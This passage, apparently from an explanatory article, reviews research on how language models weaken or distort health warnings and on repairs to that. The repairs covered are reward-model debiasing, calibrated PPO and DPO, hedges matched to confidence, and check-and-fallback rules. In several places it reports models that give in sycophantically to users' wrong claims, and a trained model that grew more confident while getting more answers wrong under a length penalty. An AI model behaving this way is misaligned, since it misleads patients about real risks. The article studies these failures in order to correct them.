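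Developers would need to test the exact wording of any such prompt. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, its summaries overgeneralised more often. An instruction about certainty also doesn't cover words like "serious" or "immediately", so a prompt for warnings would have to mention severity, timing and the action to take. Belem and colleagues suggest adding a few examples of good rewrites, but they didn't test this.

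### Repairing the reward model

A prompt leaves the model's training as it was. Fein and colleagues worked further upstream, on reward models that score hedged answers too low. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. Record the list of numbers, h, that the network computes just before it scores each answer.
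3. Average these lists separately for hedged and plain answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging.
4. For every new answer, subtract the part of h that lies along p, then let the model compute its score.

In symbols, the fourth step is:

new h = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. With α at 1, the correction reduced the bias in all five reward models. The models then tended to score the plain answer higher on questions they could answer correctly and the hedged one higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

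The researchers used the same technique on answers that stated low, medium or high confidence. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level each reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
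| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

A correction that was too strong removed useful information along with the bias, and the best α differed between models. A developer would therefore need to choose α for warnings by testing it on texts whose true risk is known.

Fein and colleagues derived the hedging direction from sentences in which the speaker admits doubt, so it may not cover the "may" in "this drug may damage the liver". They also didn't train a language model with the corrected scores. The technique failed on sycophancy because reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. It probably wouldn't stop a model from giving in to a patient who insists that a second dose is safe.

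### Changing what training rewards

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on answers with random confidence ratings attached. The reward model learns to score a preferred answer higher when its confidence rating is high, and a rejected answer higher when its confidence rating is low.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from an answer, scores what is left, and compares the score with a running average of recent scores:

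reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average score is 1.0, two invented answers would earn these rewards:

| Score without the rating | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

High confidence now pays only when the answer is better than usual.

Leng and colleagues compared PPO-M and PPO-C with ordinary PPO on two models, six sets of questions and two kinds of prompt. PPO-C reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did so in 23. The average gap was 36 percentage points with ordinary PPO, 31 with PPO-M and 30 with PPO-C. Accuracy stayed about the same.

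However, the models became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. PPO-M improved this measure in about half of the comparisons and PPO-C in two-thirds. When Llama 3 8B answered commonsense questions directly, PPO-C cut the gap from 17 points to 5, but the measure stayed at 0.58. The model seems to have become less confident about everything. The same change in a health answer would add as much doubt to a sound warning as to a false reassurance.

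A version for DPO did better on this point. In all 12 comparisons, Mistral 7B separated right from wrong answers better with it than with ordinary DPO. On school mathematics solved step by step, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 points to 19. Some of that drop came from extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reduced the gap to 35.

Krasitskii and colleagues tried to restore emotional tone rather than confidence. Their method reduces the KL penalty for any word that a word list or classifier marks as emotional. In their main setting, the penalty for these words is 70% of its usual size. The variance of sentiment across summaries rose from 0.121 to 0.158, and human ratings of emotional expression rose from 2.1 to 2.9. Both remained below the SFT model's values.

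The paper reports that the method reduced the loss of sentiment by 18% to 22%, but the paper's variances imply a reduction of 42% at this setting and 52% at a stronger one. The explanation is doubtful too, since weakening the pull towards the more emotional SFT model shouldn't bring the emotion back. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on it. Even if the method works, it lowers the penalty on "wonderful" as well as "terrible", and it does nothing to preserve stated frequencies such as "in about 1 in 100 patients".

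### Hedges that match the model's own confidence

Three other methods try to make a model's hedges match its confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question ten times and estimated its confidence in an answer from how many of its other answers did not contradict it. They then chose a hedge for that confidence level from a table, such as "possible" for 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%, worked it into the answer, and trained the model on the results.

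Success was measured with a score that is 1 when hedges match confidence perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 afterwards. Before training, asking for hedges in the prompt had raised the scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the questions.

Some of the resulting sentences show a danger for warnings. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, a trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. It attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to more than half of its answers on the main test because it rarely gave the same answer twice. Such wording is merely odd in a quiz, but a model with 25% confidence that a drug damages the liver would write, "It is unlikely that this drug damages the liver." The patient would mistake the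 model's uncertainty for evidence that the drug is safe. "I don't know whether this drug damages the liver" would be more honest and much safer.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used separate stages to score a model's confidence and to put it into words. In the first stage, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, rewarding scores that matched the consistency of its answers. The model also predicted how well its scores matched. If an answer's scores were better than average, training gave that answer extra weight based on how accurate the prediction was. In the second stage, another language model replaced the scores with suitable hedges and adjusted the style for the intended audience.

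They used a refined version of the same score, averaged over ten tests. Every row except the last shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models, either before the second stage or with competing methods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
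| With self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After rewriting into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Accuracy didn't fall, and human judges nearly always preferred the wording to what Eikema and colleagues' method produced. The training used 2,000 trivia questions, but the gains carried over to mathematics and science. This is the strongest result of the three for answers a model gives from memory.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, left the original model unchanged. They estimated its confidence in an answer and corrected the estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose answers they knew. A confidence of 90% could become 65% if the model was usually overconfident. They then searched a list for hedges that convey the corrected figure and had another model rewrite the answer using one. When they estimated confidence from agreement between repeated answers,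 calibration error fell by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions.

Their list records the average confidence each hedge conveys and how much readings of it vary. That suits words like "possible", which people read in very different ways. However, the readings came from three small language models rather than from people, so nobody knows whether patients would understand the rewritten answers as intended.

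All three methods start from the model's confidence in its own answer, which is the wrong measure to use when the model is passing on someone else's warning. If a leaflet gives a 1% risk of liver damage, the summary should also give 1%, however confident the model is. Agreement between repeated answers can even hide the error. If a model drops "may" from all ten summaries, the summaries agree, and the method treats the stronger claim as certain.

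Yeh and colleagues' search could be adapted to this task by replacing the model's confidence with the probability stated in the source. If the source says 1%, the system would look for a phrase that readers take to mean 1%, and keep the number if no phrase is close enough. They did not test this use, and it would need ratings from people reading about hazards.

### Rules for the finished text

Simple rules can protect a warning without retraining the model. One is to copy the source's warning word for word and let the model rewrite only the rest. Copying can't change the odds, severity or instruction, so the argument for it relies more on logic than on experiments. However, the warning can still end up far down a list, and any confusing wording remains. Copying also doesn't help someone who needs a translation or a patient who asked for a simpler version of a leaflet. The model could add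 a plain explanation below the original, but the two might disagree.

A second rule is to print the number beside the probability word. The reader experiments on official probability tables directly support this. The model must take the number from the source, because an invented one would be worse than none. Where the warning's writers couldn't give the odds, as with the FDA's warning about Veozah, the summary should say so.

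The third rule is to compare the rewrite with the source before anyone sees it. Kaliutau's checklist made model judges much better at catching planted changes. Belem and colleagues propose generating several rewrites and rejecting those that change the certainty. Their prompted models still changed the certainty in about 40% of paraphrases, so if attempts were independent, three in a row would fail about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The real figure would probably be higher, because a sentence that is hard to paraphrase once is likely to be hard again.

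The checker will also make mistakes, as GPT-5.4 mini sometimes did when it judged certainty. A false rejection costs little if the system can try again, but a missed change reaches the reader. A cautious system would therefore use strict checks and fall back on the original wording when every rewrite fails:

1. Find each warning in the source and record its odds, severity, timing and instruction.
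2. Rewrite the text, keeping every number.
3. Check each recorded item against the rewrite.
4. If an item is missing or different, try again.
5. After three failures, print the source's warning unchanged.

This proposed procedure combines the three rules. It works only when there is a source, so it can't detect when a model omits a warning it should have given from its own knowledge.

### When one repair causes another problem

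Removing one bias from the reward can push the model towards a different one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They produced an example by training Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table compares results without this length penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

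| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident while getting more answers wrong. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty worked.

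Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, because hedges take up words. Stating the odds of a side effect or telling the user to call a doctor also takes up words, so a developer who shortens answers to keep warnings from getting buried might end up removing them. The experiment didn't test for this.

They also proved that any test that scores a fixed set of answers can miss the problem. After training, the model writes different answers from those in the test set, and the new bias may appear only in the model's new answers. In their proof, four starting models give identical results on the fixed test, but the same repair fully succeeds in one, introduces a side effect in another and makes the other two worse. They reviewed 30 published works on such repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

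The 30 included a method by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study. When Lamparth and colleagues used the method's length correction to choose the best of many answers, quality improved with four of the five reward models but fell with the fifth.

They advise using the repaired reward to select answers or train a model briefly, then measuring what that model writes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model. For warnings, a developer would also need to track the odds, severity, urgency and instruction. Even then, the test could rule out substitution only among the traits it measured.

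### The cost of warning too much

Rewarding stronger wording everywhere would be the simplest way to stop a model from weakening warnings, but it would also strengthen warnings about trivial or poorly supported risks. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 health questions describe an emergency, and two models differ in how readily they tell people to seek urgent care.

| | Selective model | Model that warns readily |
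| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies that get an urgent warning | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 of 980 | 490 of 980 |
| Share of urgent warnings that are real | 27% | 4% |

The second model catches two more emergencies but raises 441 more false alarms. If 80% of people act on the selective model's warnings, about 14 of the 20 emergencies get help. The second model matches that only if 72% of people keep acting on its warnings, even though 96% of those warnings are false.

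The resistance to highly severe alcohol labels suggests that some people would stop listening, though how quickly is unknown. False alarms can also do harm directly, for example if a frightened patient stops taking a medicine they need.

A method for keeping a warning's strength has to count both exaggeration and understatement as errors. A rewrite fails if it deletes a justified "may" or drops "serious". The two errors needn't carry the same penalty, since missing a liver failure is usually worse than an unnecessary phone call. But if exaggeration carries no penalty, training will favour the strongest wording.
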